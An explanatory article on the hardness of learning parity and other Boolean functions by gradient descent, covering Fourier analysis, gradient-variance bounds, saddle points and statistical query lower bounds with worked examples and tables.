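# Hard Boolean functions and the limits of learning by gradient descent

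## Parity functions, neural networks and training by gradient descent

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of bits and returns a single bit. Parity, one of the simplest, indicates whether the number of ones among certain input bits is even or odd. It is the standard example in machine learning theory of a function that is easy to compute but hard to learn. A small neural network can represent it, and a few dozen labelled examples are enough to work out which bits it depends on. Yet gradient descent, the method behind almost all neural network training, usually fails to find it once the inputs are a few tens of bits long and the parity involves many of them.

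### Boolean functions as sums of parities

Let d be the number of input bits. Most of the literature writes a bit as +1 or −1, with +1 standing for 0 and −1 for 1, because parity then becomes a plain product. For a set S of bit positions, the parity on S is

χ_S(x) = the product of x_i over all i in S.

With S = {1, 3, 4} and x = (−1, +1, +1, −1), the parity is (−1)(+1)(−1) = +1. Flipping any single bit in S changes the sign of the parity, which doesn't depend on the bits outside S. If S contains k of the d bits, the parity is sparse when k is a small fixed number, dense when k grows with d, and full when k = d.

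Nearly all the results below assume uniform inputs, meaning each of the 2^d possible inputs is equally likely. The correlation between two functions f and g is then the average of f(x)·g(x) over all inputs. Each agreement contributes +1 and each disagreement −1, so the correlation equals 1 minus twice the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. It is 1 when the functions are identical and 0 when they agree on exactly half the inputs, which is the agreement expected from guessing.

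Parities matter beyond their own difficulty because every other function of d bits is a weighted sum of them, with exactly one possible choice of weights. Mathematicians call this sum the Fourier expansion, by analogy with splitting a sound into pure tones, and the weight on χ_S is the function's Fourier coefficient on S. O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, the standard textbook on the subject, starts with the AND of two bits, where −1 stands for "true". AND equals −1 when both bits are −1 and +1 otherwise. For each of the four inputs, take a small polynomial that equals 1 there and 0 at the other three, multiply it by the value of AND at that input, and add up the four:

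AND(x₁, x₂) = ¼(1+x₁)(1+x₂) + ¼(1−x₁)(1+x₂) + ¼(1+x₁)(1−x₂) − ¼(1−x₁)(1−x₂)

= ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

There is a quicker route, since the Fourier coefficient on S is simply the correlation between the function and χ_S. Take the majority of three bits. The bit x₁ disagrees with the majority only when the other two bits both oppose it, which happens on 2 of the 8 inputs, so its coefficient is 1 − 2·(2/8) = ½. The same goes for x₂ and x₃. The product x₁x₂x₃ agrees with the majority only when all three bits are equal, so it disagrees on 6 of the 8 inputs and its coefficient is −½. The constant term and the products of two bits get zero: reversing all three bits reverses the majority but leaves those terms unchanged, so their contributions cancel in pairs. Hence

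Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The degree of a function is the size of the largest parity in its expansion, so AND has degree 2 and majority on three bits has degree 3. A parity on k bits has degree k and only one term. That last fact is what hurts a learner. Majority has a coefficient of ½ on each single bit, so anyone who tests the bits one at a time gets a clue from every one of them. Parity on two or more bits offers no such clue, and a short calculation shows how complete the silence is. Take two different sets S and T:

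χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) = the product of the bits that lie in exactly one of the two sets, because a shared bit contributes x_i² = 1;

the average of that product = the product of the averages = 0, because the bits are independent, each averages 0, and at least one is left over.

For example, if S = {1, 2, 3} and T = {1, 2}, the product of the two parities is x₃, which is +1 half the time. So someone who has identified 29 of the 30 relevant bits, and predicts with the parity of those 29, is right on exactly half of all inputs, the same as someone who has identified none. Combining the 29 bits in some other way doesn't help. Any function that ignores a bit of S takes the same value on two inputs that differ only in that bit, while the parity takes opposite values, so the function is right on exactly one of the two. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) concludes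 that a learner has to identify all the relevant variables to succeed.

This does not yet settle whether parity is hard to learn, because "hard" can refer to different obstacles. There may be no network of reasonable size that computes the function, the examples may not contain enough information to identify it, or a good network may exist and the examples may suffice, but the training procedure does not find it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against conflating the existence of a simple predictor with the learner's access to the statistics that would identify it. For parity, these obstacles can be clearly separated.

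### A small network that computes parity

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

N(x) = the sum over units j of u_j · [w_j·x + b_j]₊,

where [z]₊ equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit, called a ReLU, takes a weighted sum of the input bits, adds a constant b_j (its bias) and cuts off negative results. The output adds up the units with weights u_j.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that k + 1 such units compute the parity on any set of k bits exactly. They describe the result as folklore. The idea is that parity depends on the input only through m, the number of −1s inside S, and m is easy to obtain from a weighted sum. Give every hidden unit the same input weights, −1 on the bits in S and 0 elsewhere. The weighted sum is then 2m − k. Number the units from 0 to k and give unit j the bias k + 1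 − 2j, so that its value is [2m + 1 − 2j]₊. Unit j stays at zero until m reaches j, equals 1 there, and grows by 2 for each further −1. The output weight is 1 for unit 0 and 4j·(−1)^j for every other unit. For a parity of three bits this gives:

| m (number of −1s in S) | Unit 0, weight 1 | Unit 1, weight −4 | Unit 2, weight 8 | Unit 3, weight −12 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
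| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 − 12 + 8 = +1 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 − 20 + 24 − 12 = −1 |

Each unit that switches on reverses the direction of the output, so the output zigzags between +1 and −1 until all the units are on. By this construction, a parity on 30 bits needs 31 hidden units, which is tiny by modern standards. The weights also stay moderate, as Shoshani and Shamir bound the length of the whole weight vector by 6k^(3/2).

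### Recovering the hidden bits from examples

Suppose a learner must identify an unknown set S from random inputs labeled with their correct parities. Two different parities have zero correlation, so they disagree on half of all inputs, and each random example eliminates any given wrong candidate with probability one half. With d = 30 there are 2^30 candidate sets, about a billion. After 40 examples, a particular wrong candidate survives with probability 2^−40, so the chance that any wrong candidate is left is below one in a thousand. If the learner knows in advance that only k bits matter, it needs even fewer examples, about k log d according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). For three relevant bits out of 30, there are only 4,060 candidates, and 22 examples are enough to reduce the chance that any wrong candidate survives to below one in a thousand.

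Testing a billion candidates one after another would be slow, but it is also unnecessary. Go back to writing bits as 0 and 1. The parity becomes a sum modulo 2, meaning that only the remainder after division by 2 counts, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Let s_i be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. Every example is then a linear equation in the unknowns s_i, and school algebra solves the system. Here are four examples of a parity on some of four bits:

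- (a) input 1101, label 0: s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0
- (b) input 0110, label 1: s₂ + s₃ = 1
- (c) input 1001, label 0: s₁ + s₄ = 0
- (d) input 1110, label 0: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding (a) and (c) cancels s₁ and s₄ and leaves s₂ = 0. Equation (b) then gives s₃ = 1. Equations (a), (b) and (c) together allow two answers, S = {3} and S = {1, 3, 4}. Equation (d) gives s₁ = 1, and (c) then gives s₄ = 1, so the hidden set is {1, 3, 4}.

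This procedure is Gaussian elimination. The number of operations grows roughly as d³, so 30 bits take some tens of thousands of operations, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. The method relies on every label being correct, and noisy labels make the problem much harder. With clean labels, neither data nor computation is an obstacle to learning parity.

### Training by gradient descent

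Training starts from a network with a fixed layout and undecided weights, here the numbers w_j, b_j and u_j. A loss function condenses the network's errors into one number. Squared loss averages (N(x) − y)², where y is the correct label. Hinge loss averages the larger of 0 and 1 − y·N(x), which vanishes once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent then repeats a single step many times:

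new weights = old weights − (step size) × gradient.

Each step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Practitioners usually draw the starting weights, called the initialisation, at random, often from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The full gradient is an average over all inputs, and there are about a billion possible 30-bit inputs. In practice, each step therefore uses a noisy estimate of the gradient, computed from a small random batch of perhaps 64 examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

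Strong learning means reaching any desired accuracy, while weak learning means only beating chance by a margin that shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/d. For example, suppose training on a parity of 31 bits produced a network that computes the majority of the same 31 bits. The majority disagrees with the parity on about 57% of inputs, so reversing the network's answers gives about 57% accuracy. This is only weak learning, but it already requires finding every relevant bit.

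*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) gives the usual formal version of the problem. The set S is drawn at random from all 2^d subsets. The learner knows that the target is a parity but not which one, and the number of descent steps must be polynomial in d, meaning bounded by a fixed power of d. This limit rules out brute force, whose running time doubles with every extra bit.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah chose a random subset of d input bits, labelled uniform random inputs with its parity, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on the hinge loss. As d grew, the accuracy after a given number of training steps fell, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than random guessing in any reasonable time. It had 300 hidden units, although 31 are enough to compute the parity, and about 40 examples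 would have identified the target, so neither the size of the network nor a lack of information can explain the failure. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), a network also failed at a visual version of the task, which was to tell whether an image contained an even or an odd number of black dots.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues traced their failures to the gradient itself, which at any given weights is almost identical whichever parity produced the labels. They did not find that the failures were explained by training getting stuck in a spurious local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change makes the loss worse although better settings exist elsewhere. A more recent theorem points the same way. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different network, a tree of d − 1 small nodes that each combine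 two bits, which computes the full parity exactly. In that network, no spurious local minimum of the minimum-norm kind covered by the theorem blocks the way to the solution. The paper nevertheless finds that getting from a half-learned parity to a complete one can be very difficult.

Gradient descent can learn some parities. Ordinary networks learn sparse parities efficiently when k is a small constant, and the proven failures begin when both k and d − k grow with d. For the full parity, *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that success depends on the initial weights. Gradient descent succeeds from random weights of +1 and −1, but fails when enough Gaussian noise is added to them. Shoshani and Shamir note that SGD can even be made to carry out Gaussian elimination, given a sufficiently contrived network and starting point. The failure is therefore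 specific to dense parities learned with the kinds of network and random initialization that people normally use.

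## Why the gradient says almost nothing about the target

Gradient descent can find a parity only if the gradient depends on which parity produced the labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked out how strong that dependence is. For a network with its current weights and a class H of possible targets, such as all parities on d bits, each target produces its own labels and therefore its own gradient, averaged over all inputs. If these gradients are nearly the same, a training step moves the weights in almost the same way whichever target is correct.

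### A bound that holds for every network

Define the variance of the gradient as the average squared distance between the gradient for a randomly drawn target and the mean gradient over the whole class. The theorem states that, at any setting of the weights,

variance of the gradient ≤ G² / |H|,

where |H| is the number of targets in the class. G describes how strongly the network's output reacts to its weights. To compute it, take the slope of the output with respect to each weight on one input, square the slopes, add them up, and average the sum over all inputs. G² is that average, or any larger number.

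The theorem requires any two targets in H to be uncorrelated, and the average of h(x)² to be at most 1 for each target h. The loss must be the squared loss, here with a factor of ½, or a function of label times output whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The second option includes the hinge loss and requires labels of +1 and −1. The output must be differentiable with respect to every weight. The theorem assumes nothing about the depth, width or wiring of the network, so a different architecture can change G but not |H|. All 2^d parities on d bits are uncorrelated, so the variance of their gradients is at most G²/2^d.

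The proof for the squared loss takes only a few lines. Write p(x) for the network's output and g_j(x) for the slope of that output with respect to weight j. The entry of the gradient for weight j is then

average of (p(x) − h(x))·g_j(x) = average of p(x)·g_j(x) − average of h(x)·g_j(x).

The average of p(x)·g_j(x) does not depend on the target h, so h affects the gradient only through the average of h(x)·g_j(x), which is the correlation between h and g_j. How much we can learn about the target from the gradient therefore depends on how strongly a single function can correlate with many different targets.

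For parities, the Fourier expansion settles this. The correlation of g_j with the parity on S is the Fourier coefficient of g_j on S, and the squares of all the coefficients add up to the average of g_j(x)². The reason is that squaring the expansion and averaging removes every product of two different parities. The majority of three bits illustrates the rule: its four coefficients are ½, ½, ½ and −½, their squares add up to 1, and the average of a squared ±1 function is also 1. For other classes of uncorrelated targets, the sum of the squared correlations is at most the average of g_j(x)². This is Bessel's inequality. Dividing by the number of targets gives

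average over targets of (correlation of h with g_j)² ≤ (average of g_j(x)²) / |H|.

Summing over all the weights turns the right-hand side into G²/|H|, which bounds the average squared distance between the gradients and the part they all share. The average squared distance from the mean gradient is no larger, because the mean minimizes average squared distance. This completes the proof.

So the squared correlations between each slope function g_j and all the targets in the class have a limited sum. Adding weights to the network adds more slope functions but raises G² by the same amount.

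A similar argument works for the hinge loss and others like it. On a given input, the loss has one slope with respect to the output if the label is +1 and another if the label is −1. The slope equals the mean of the two plus the label times half their difference. The label therefore affects the gradient only through its correlation with a function that does not depend on the target, and Bessel's inequality applies again.

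Under the squared loss, the part of the gradient that all targets share equals the gradient of ½·(average of p(x)²), so following it shrinks the output towards zero on every input. Zero is the best possible output when the labels are coin flips. Training can therefore seem to make progress at first, as the loss falls, and then stall at ½, the loss of a network that always outputs 0. Using the loss instead of its gradient does not help, because the target affects the loss only through its correlation with p, which is just as small for most parities.

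### What the bound means in numbers

The signal, meaning the typical size of the part of the gradient that depends on the target, is the square root of the variance. For parities on d bits, the signal is at most about G/2^(d/2), which is G/32,768 at d = 30.

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of B random examples. Each example contributes a term of typical size G, so the average over the batch fluctuates by about G/√B. For a batch of 64, this sampling noise is about G/8, roughly 4,000 times the signal at d = 30. The noise falls to the size of the signal only when B reaches 2^d.

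| Input bits d | Number of parities | Signal at most about | Examples for the noise to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | G/6 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | G/32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million | G/1,024 | about 1 million |
| 30 | about 1 billion | G/32,768 | about 1 billion |
| 48 | about 280 trillion | G/17 million | about 280 trillion |

The 2017 random-parity experiment, which stalled at about 30 bits, fits this table. At d = 10, a thousand examples, or about 16 batches of 64, reduce the noise to the level of the signal. At d = 30, this takes a billion examples per step. A current accelerator can quickly run a billion 30-bit inputs through a 300-unit network, so 30 bits was only a practical limit of ordinary training at the time. But each extra bit doubles the number of examples needed. A learner with 2^d examples has also seen about as many examples as there are possible inputs, so it could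 have stored most of the answers.

Rounding adds a separate limit. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers carry 24 significant binary digits, so rounding can change a value by up to one part in 2^24, or about 17 million. At d = 48 the signal is also about one part in 2^24 of G, so even a gradient averaged over all inputs would lose it to rounding, provided the numbers being added are of size G. Small floating-point numbers keep their relative precision, so the point at which the signal vanishes depends on how the computation is arranged.

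All of these figures describe an average over targets. At d = 30, the bound implies that at any given weights, fewer than one parity in a thousand shifts the gradient by more than a thousandth of G. The exceptions can include sparse parities. Only 4,526 of the billion parities on 30 bits involve three bits or fewer, so all of them could have a large effect on the gradient with little effect on the average. Applied to the 4,060 parities on exactly three of the 30 bits, the theorem allows a signal as large as G/64, which would take about 4,000 examples to detect. The actual signal may be smaller, but counting targets no longer rules out a large one. For the roughly 155 million parities on exactly 15 of the 30 bits, the limit is only about G/12,500.

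### From one gradient to a whole training run

The theorem concerns a single gradient at weights chosen without knowledge of the target, so it leaves open whether small signals could accumulate over a training run and steer the weights towards the right answer. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, rules this out for algorithms that receive each gradient with an error of up to ε. He supposes that the algorithm receives the class mean whenever the true gradient lies within ε of it. As long as this happens at every step, the path of the weights does not depend on the target.

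Shamir applied the argument to targets on real-valued inputs, but it also works for parities. At each step, the share of parities whose gradient lies farther than ε from the mean is at most G²/(2^d·ε²). For d = 30 and ε = G/8, the size of the sampling noise in a batch of 64, this bound is about one in 17 million. If G bounds the network's sensitivity throughout the run, the chance that any gradient revealed something about the target is still below one in ten after 1.6 million steps. The link between uncorrelated targets and hard learning predates deep learning and comes from the theory of statistical queries, which gives general lower bounds for algorithms that receive only noisy averages.

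This argument is weak where it assumes that the error replaces the gradient with its mean. The error in a real batch comes from particular examples and their labels, and 64 correctly labelled examples almost certainly determine a 30-bit parity, even though averaging hides that information. *Provable limitations of deep learning* pointed out in 2018 that the 2017 theorem does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails, and conjectured that it could succeed with carefully chosen initial weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* then proved that it can, with small enough batches and initial weights that do not depend on the target. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about training that averages over many examples, but weaker evidence about training that processes a few at a time.

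A fixed training set is less of a problem for the argument. Two parities are no longer exactly uncorrelated on n random examples, but *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that, with probability close to 1, every pair in a class of exponentially many parities has a correlation of at most √(4d/n). For d = 30 bits and n = 1,000,000 examples, that bound is about 0.011. The same reasoning about noisy gradients still works with correlations this weak.

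The argument also depends on the random choice of target. As Shoshani and Shamir point out, a bound over a class shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity. It does not explain why one fixed parity, such as the full one, is hard in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted the same limitation. The full parity is learnable with a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input one element at a time and keeps a running memory.

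### Periodic functions of real-valued inputs

Shamir found the same behaviour with inputs that are vectors of real numbers. If bits are written as 0 and 1, the parity on S equals cos(π·m), where m is the number of ones in S, so it is a periodic function of a weighted sum. Shamir studied targets of the general form ψ(w*·x), where ψ is any function that has period 1, stays between −1 and +1 and has bounded variation, meaning that its total rise and fall over a finite interval is finite. The hidden quantity is now the direction of the vector w*.

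The simplest example is to fit cos(2π w*·x) with a function of exactly the same form, cos(2π w·x), when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Unless w is close to zero, the average squared error is very nearly

1 − exp(−2π²|w − w*|²) − exp(−2π²|w + w*|²).

The error has only two minima, w* and −w*, which give the same function and have zero error. Away from them, the error is almost constant. At a distance of ½ from w* it is 0.7 percent below 1, and at a distance of 1 it is about three billionths below 1. In high dimensions, two random vectors of length 2 are nearly at right angles, so they lie about 2.8 apart, and the error at that distance differs from 1 by less than 10^−68. The smallest positive number 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10^−45. Scaling up the gradient there before each step would require knowing it to a precision that no practical computation reaches.

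Shamir's theorem extends this to any network trained on such targets, provided that the input distribution is smooth enough. The exact condition concerns the square root of the probability density, split into waves of different frequencies. Let ε(r) be the share of its size that lies at frequencies above r. If w* has length 2r and a random direction, the variance of the gradient is at most a constant times

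G_w·(e^(−cd) + ε(r) + ε(2r) + ε(3r) + …),

where c is a positive constant and G_w bounds the average squared slope, the quantity written G² above. For a Gaussian distribution, ε(r) shrinks like e^(−c′r²) for another constant c′, so the variance is exponentially small in whichever is smaller, d or r². Mixtures of smooth distributions also qualify.

Both d and r therefore have to be reasonably large. If w* is short, the target goes through less than one oscillation over the typical range of inputs, and gradient descent may be able to follow its slope. If d is small, there are few well-separated directions to confuse. When both are large, gradient descent fails for the same reason as it does for parity. Multiplying the smooth density by a rapid wave shifts the density's frequencies close to w* and −w*. Targets with well-separated directions therefore have almost no frequencies in common and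 are almost uncorrelated, and a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many such directions.

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) extends the hardness of learning these functions from gradient descent to every polynomial-time algorithm, under cryptographic assumptions. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends it to small networks with noisy labels, by building ReLU networks with one hidden layer that match a periodic function on the interval from −R to R using a number of units proportional to R. Parity with clean labels is not hard for every algorithm, since Gaussian elimination solves it quickly.

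### Vanishing gradients, local minima and saddle points

Training can fail for other reasons, and in each case the loss stops falling. The remedies differ, so it helps to distinguish the causes.

Vanishing gradients are a different problem, in which the gradient becomes too small. The gradient for an early layer includes the product of the slopes of all the later layers. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many older networks used in place of the ReLU, has a slope of at most ¼, so ten layers of sigmoids can shrink the gradient about a millionfold. Better starting weights or different activation functions often fix this. Parity is hard to learn even for a network with a single hidden layer, and the part of the gradient that is the same for every target parity can be large. Scaling up the gradient doesn't help, because it scales up the sampling noise along with the signal.

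Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also ran a contrasting experiment, in which the targets passed a weighted sum of the inputs through a staircase function with 55 flat steps. Differentiating through the staircase gives a gradient of exactly zero, so ordinary gradient descent cannot start. They replaced the slope of the staircase with 1 in the update rule, and this gave the best results of all the methods they tried. The same change does not help with parity, because the target would affect the modified update only through the average of y·x_i for each input bit, which is zero for any parity on two or more bits.

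The gradient around a bad local minimum can be large and reliable, but it leads the weights to the wrong place. Noise from small batches can carry them over the surrounding barrier, in a time that grows exponentially with the barrier's height relative to the noise. A plateau has no barrier to cross, but the gradient there gives no useful direction, so more noise only makes the weights wander. Shamir's cosine example has no local minima apart from the two perfect solutions, but a random start in high dimensions leaves gradient descent on a plateau.

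A saddle point lies between these cases. The gradient is zero there, as at a local minimum, but the loss decreases along at least one path. How long training stays near the saddle depends on how quickly the loss falls along that path. The drop grows with the square of the distance travelled at an ordinary saddle but with a higher power at a higher-order saddle, so the path down from a higher-order saddle is almost flat at first.

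### A network with saddles but no bad local minima

The tree of two-bit nodes that computes the full parity is a tree tensor network. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* studies this family of networks in general. Each node combines a few short vectors into another vector, and its output is linear in each input vector separately. The bit 0 is represented by the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 by (0, 1). A node that computes the parity of two bits is a table of eight numbers, each 0 or 1. Since these networks can express the parity on any subset of the bits, the general hardness result for parities applies to them as it does to ReLU networks.

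The main theorem is that every minimum-norm local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, with a loss of zero. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. The theorem also requires that the connections form a tree, the network can represent the target exactly, and training uses the squared loss averaged over all inputs. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the proof.

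Dropping any one of these conditions outright can allow bad local minima. For the minimum-norm condition, the paper constructs a small network whose target has three entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. At the bad minimum, the network gets two of the three entries right, and its squared weights add up to 14, although 8 would be enough for the same output. A small change of size t can raise the missing entry by an amount of order t³ at most, but it also creates unwanted entries whose squared errors add up to order t². Every small change therefore adds more error than it removes.

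The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it may seem. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves it if the starting weights satisfy it, and a penalty on large weights makes training approach it exponentially fast. Even without it, a continuous path leads from any imperfect setting of the weights to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. But that path can be long, and gradient descent may not find it.

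Parity remains difficult because of a saddle at the point where every number in every node equals ½. There the network gives a score of ½ to both answers on every input, which is no better than guessing, although the paper describes this state as halfway to learning the parity. For d a power of two and at least 4, moving a small distance t away from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times t^(d/2 + 1). With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so at a distance of 0.1 the drop is at most a constant times 10^−17, although the constant may depend on d. Numerical checks at d = 4 and d = 8 suggest that the true exponent is d − 1, which would mean that all d − 1 nodes have to change together.

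The proof attributes this flatness to the fact that changing only some of the necessary nodes doesn't reduce the loss. At the all-½ point, every node treats the two values of each of its inputs alike. If any of the d/2 nodes that read the input bits stays unchanged, the network's output ignores that node's two bits and so has zero correlation with the full parity. The node that produces the answer must also change, because otherwise both answers get the same score. The loss therefore can't fall until all d/2 + 1 of these nodes change, and the drop is a product of at least that many small changes.

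The result does not establish that saddles cause gradient descent to fail in practice, because the paper does not prove that training runs pass close to this point, and it covers tree tensor networks, not the ReLU networks of the 2017 experiment.

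## Statistical queries and the classes of functions that are hard

The argument that explains why gradient descent fails on parities applies to any learner that receives its data only as averages. Kearns defined such learners precisely in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998). A statistical query (SQ) consists of a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and +1, and a tolerance τ. The learner receives some number within τ of the average of q(x, y) over all inputs. Kearns used queries with values 0 and 1, so each answer estimates a probability, but this makes no real difference.

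For example, let q equal 1 when the first bit and the label are both −1, and 0 otherwise. If the label is the parity of some subset S of the 30 input bits, the average of q is ¼ for all but two choices of S. It is ½ if S contains only the first bit, and 0 if S is empty, because the label is then always +1. An answer very close to ¼ therefore rules out two parities and leaves about a billion.

An efficient SQ learner may ask only polynomially many queries, and 1/τ must also be polynomial. The limit on τ is realistic because averaging q over roughly 1/τ² random examples gives an error of about τ, so polynomially many examples are enough to answer each query. Kearns wanted to find algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. If each label flips with probability η, the average of y·h(x) shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η for every function h, and the learner can correct for this by dividing by that factor.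 Every class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is therefore also learnable from noisy labels. Kearns found that practically every class known to be efficiently learnable could be learned from statistical queries, with parity as a notable exception.

Gradient descent on full gradients fits this model. With the weights fixed, the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to weight j depends only on x and y. Dividing it by M, the largest absolute value it can take, gives a valid query. The j-th entry of the gradient is M times the average of that query, so training a network with W weights for T steps takes W·T queries.

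### Counting the parities that a query can detect

Like the slope of the hinge loss, any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies it:

q(x, y) = a(x) + y·h(x), where a(x) = ½[q(x, +1) + q(x, −1)] and h(x) = ½[q(x, +1) − q(x, −1)].

The average of a(x) is the same for every target. If the label is the parity on S, the average of y·h(x) is the Fourier coefficient of h on S. Since h is between −1 and +1, the squares of its Fourier coefficients sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of the coefficients can exceed τ in absolute value.

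Suppose an adversary answers every query with the average of a(x), as if there were no signal. This answer is within the tolerance for all but at most 1/τ² parities, so after m queries at least 2^d − m/τ² parities are still consistent with every answer. Any two of them disagree on half of all inputs, so no prediction rule can be accurate for both. The learner needs about 2^d·τ² queries to narrow the candidates to one.

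The limit of 1/τ² parities per query is tight in some cases. The AND of two bits has four Fourier coefficients of size ½, so a query with h = AND and tolerance just below ½ can detect four parities.

With d = 30 and τ = 0.01, each query eliminates at most 10,000 parities, so the learner needs about 107,000 queries. This is a weak bound for the 300-unit network from the 2017 experiment, which has 9,600 weights and makes that many queries in 11 steps. The count allows each weight to eliminate its own 10,000 parities. Shamir's argument gives a stricter limit because it measures the error of the whole gradient at once. Even so, the count grows very quickly with d, and at d = 60 a network with 600 hidden units would need about 3 billion steps.

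### Statistical query dimension

The proof assumes that the targets are uncorrelated, but small correlations weaken the result only slightly. Blum, Furst and colleagues turned this observation into a general measure, the SQ dimension, in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994). The SQ dimension of a class is the largest number s such that the class contains s functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/s in absolute value. Blum and colleagues used the stricter threshold 1/s³, while recent work such as *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) uses 1/s.

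Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, presents a short proof by Szörényi of the resulting bound. Take a query with label-dependent part h, and let A be the set of those s functions whose correlation with h is at least τ. The correlation of h with the sum of the functions in A is then at least |A|·τ. It cannot exceed the root mean square of that sum, because h stays between −1 and +1. The mean square of the sum is |A|, from each function multiplied by itself, plus at most |A|²/s from the pairs. Hence

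|A|²·τ² ≤ |A| + |A|²/s, which gives |A| ≤ s/(sτ² − 1) when sτ² is greater than 1.

The same limit applies to functions with correlations of −τ or below, so each "no signal" reply eliminates at most 2s/(sτ² − 1) functions. The learner needs about (sτ² − 1)/2 queries.

A small SQ dimension also guarantees that a class can be learned at least weakly from statistical queries. Blum and colleagues take the longest possible list of nearly uncorrelated functions and query the correlation of the label with each one. Every target must correlate noticeably with some function on the list, since otherwise it could be added to the list. With their threshold for "nearly uncorrelated", s queries of tolerance 1/(3s³) are enough to beat guessing by 1/(3s³), where s is the length of the list. This guarantees only weak learning, and the algorithm needs the list built in.

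Strong learning can be much harder than weak learning. Reyzin's example is a class of functions that are true whenever the first bit is true and otherwise equal an unknown parity. Always predicting "true" is right on three quarters of the inputs, but doing better requires learning the parity.

All 2^d parities are uncorrelated, so their SQ dimension is 2^d. For parities on exactly k bits, it is C(d, k), the number of ways to choose k of the d bits. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is d for parities. Reyzin cites a proof that the SQ dimension is at most exponential in the VC dimension, so the gap between the two is as large as possible for parities, up to a constant in the exponent.

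### Cross-predictability

The SQ dimension depends on the hardest functions in a class, even if they are rare. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon introduced a measure for the typical function in *Provable limitations of deep learning*. Draw two targets F and F′ independently from the same distribution over functions. The cross-predictability is

CP = average over F and F′ of (correlation of F with F′)².

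For parities, the squared correlation is 1 if the two draws are the same and 0 otherwise, so CP is the probability of drawing the same parity twice. This probability is 2^−d for all parities and 1/C(d, k) for parities on exactly k bits. In both cases it is the reciprocal of the SQ dimension.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* uses this quantity to bound noisy gradient descent directly. If each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and computes the gradient from m fresh examples, then

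accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ)·(1/m + CP)^(1/4).

Here J, called the junk flow, is the sum over all steps of the step size times the length of the average gradient when the labels are uniformly random. It does not depend on the target, and it stays polynomial if the size of the network, the number of steps, the step size and the range of the gradient are all polynomial. In that case, large batches and a tiny cross-predictability keep the accuracy close to ½.

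Because of the 1/m term, the bound restricts nothing when m = 1. For parities and full gradients, a sharper version holds for all sufficiently large d. It limits the accuracy to ½ + 2^(−d/10) when training takes fewer than 2^(d/10) steps, the step size and gradient range are at most 2^(d/10), and the noise variance is at least 2^(−d/10).

### How the cost depends on k

For parities on k bits, both measures depend only on C(d, k). Here are the numbers for d = 100.

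| Relevant bits k | Number of parities on k of 100 bits | Queries needed at τ = 0.01, at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 16 |
| 5 | 75 million | 7,500 |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 1.7 billion |
| 50 | 10^29 | 10^25 |
| 90 | 17 trillion | 1.7 billion |
| 97 | 161,700 | 16 |
| 99 | 100 | no bound |

A learner can always find the target by querying the correlation of the label with each of the C(d, k) candidates. For fixed k, this number grows polynomially, like d^k, although 1,000 bits already give 166 million candidates at k = 3. When k and d − k both grow with d, it eventually exceeds every polynomial.

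*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* concludes that noisy gradient descent on full gradients can learn a random k-bit parity if and only if k is constant. The "if" direction relies on a favourable network, for example one whose first layer computes all C(d, k) parities. The "only if" is too strong when read literally, because C(d, k) is also polynomial in d when d − k is constant, and the same construction works there.

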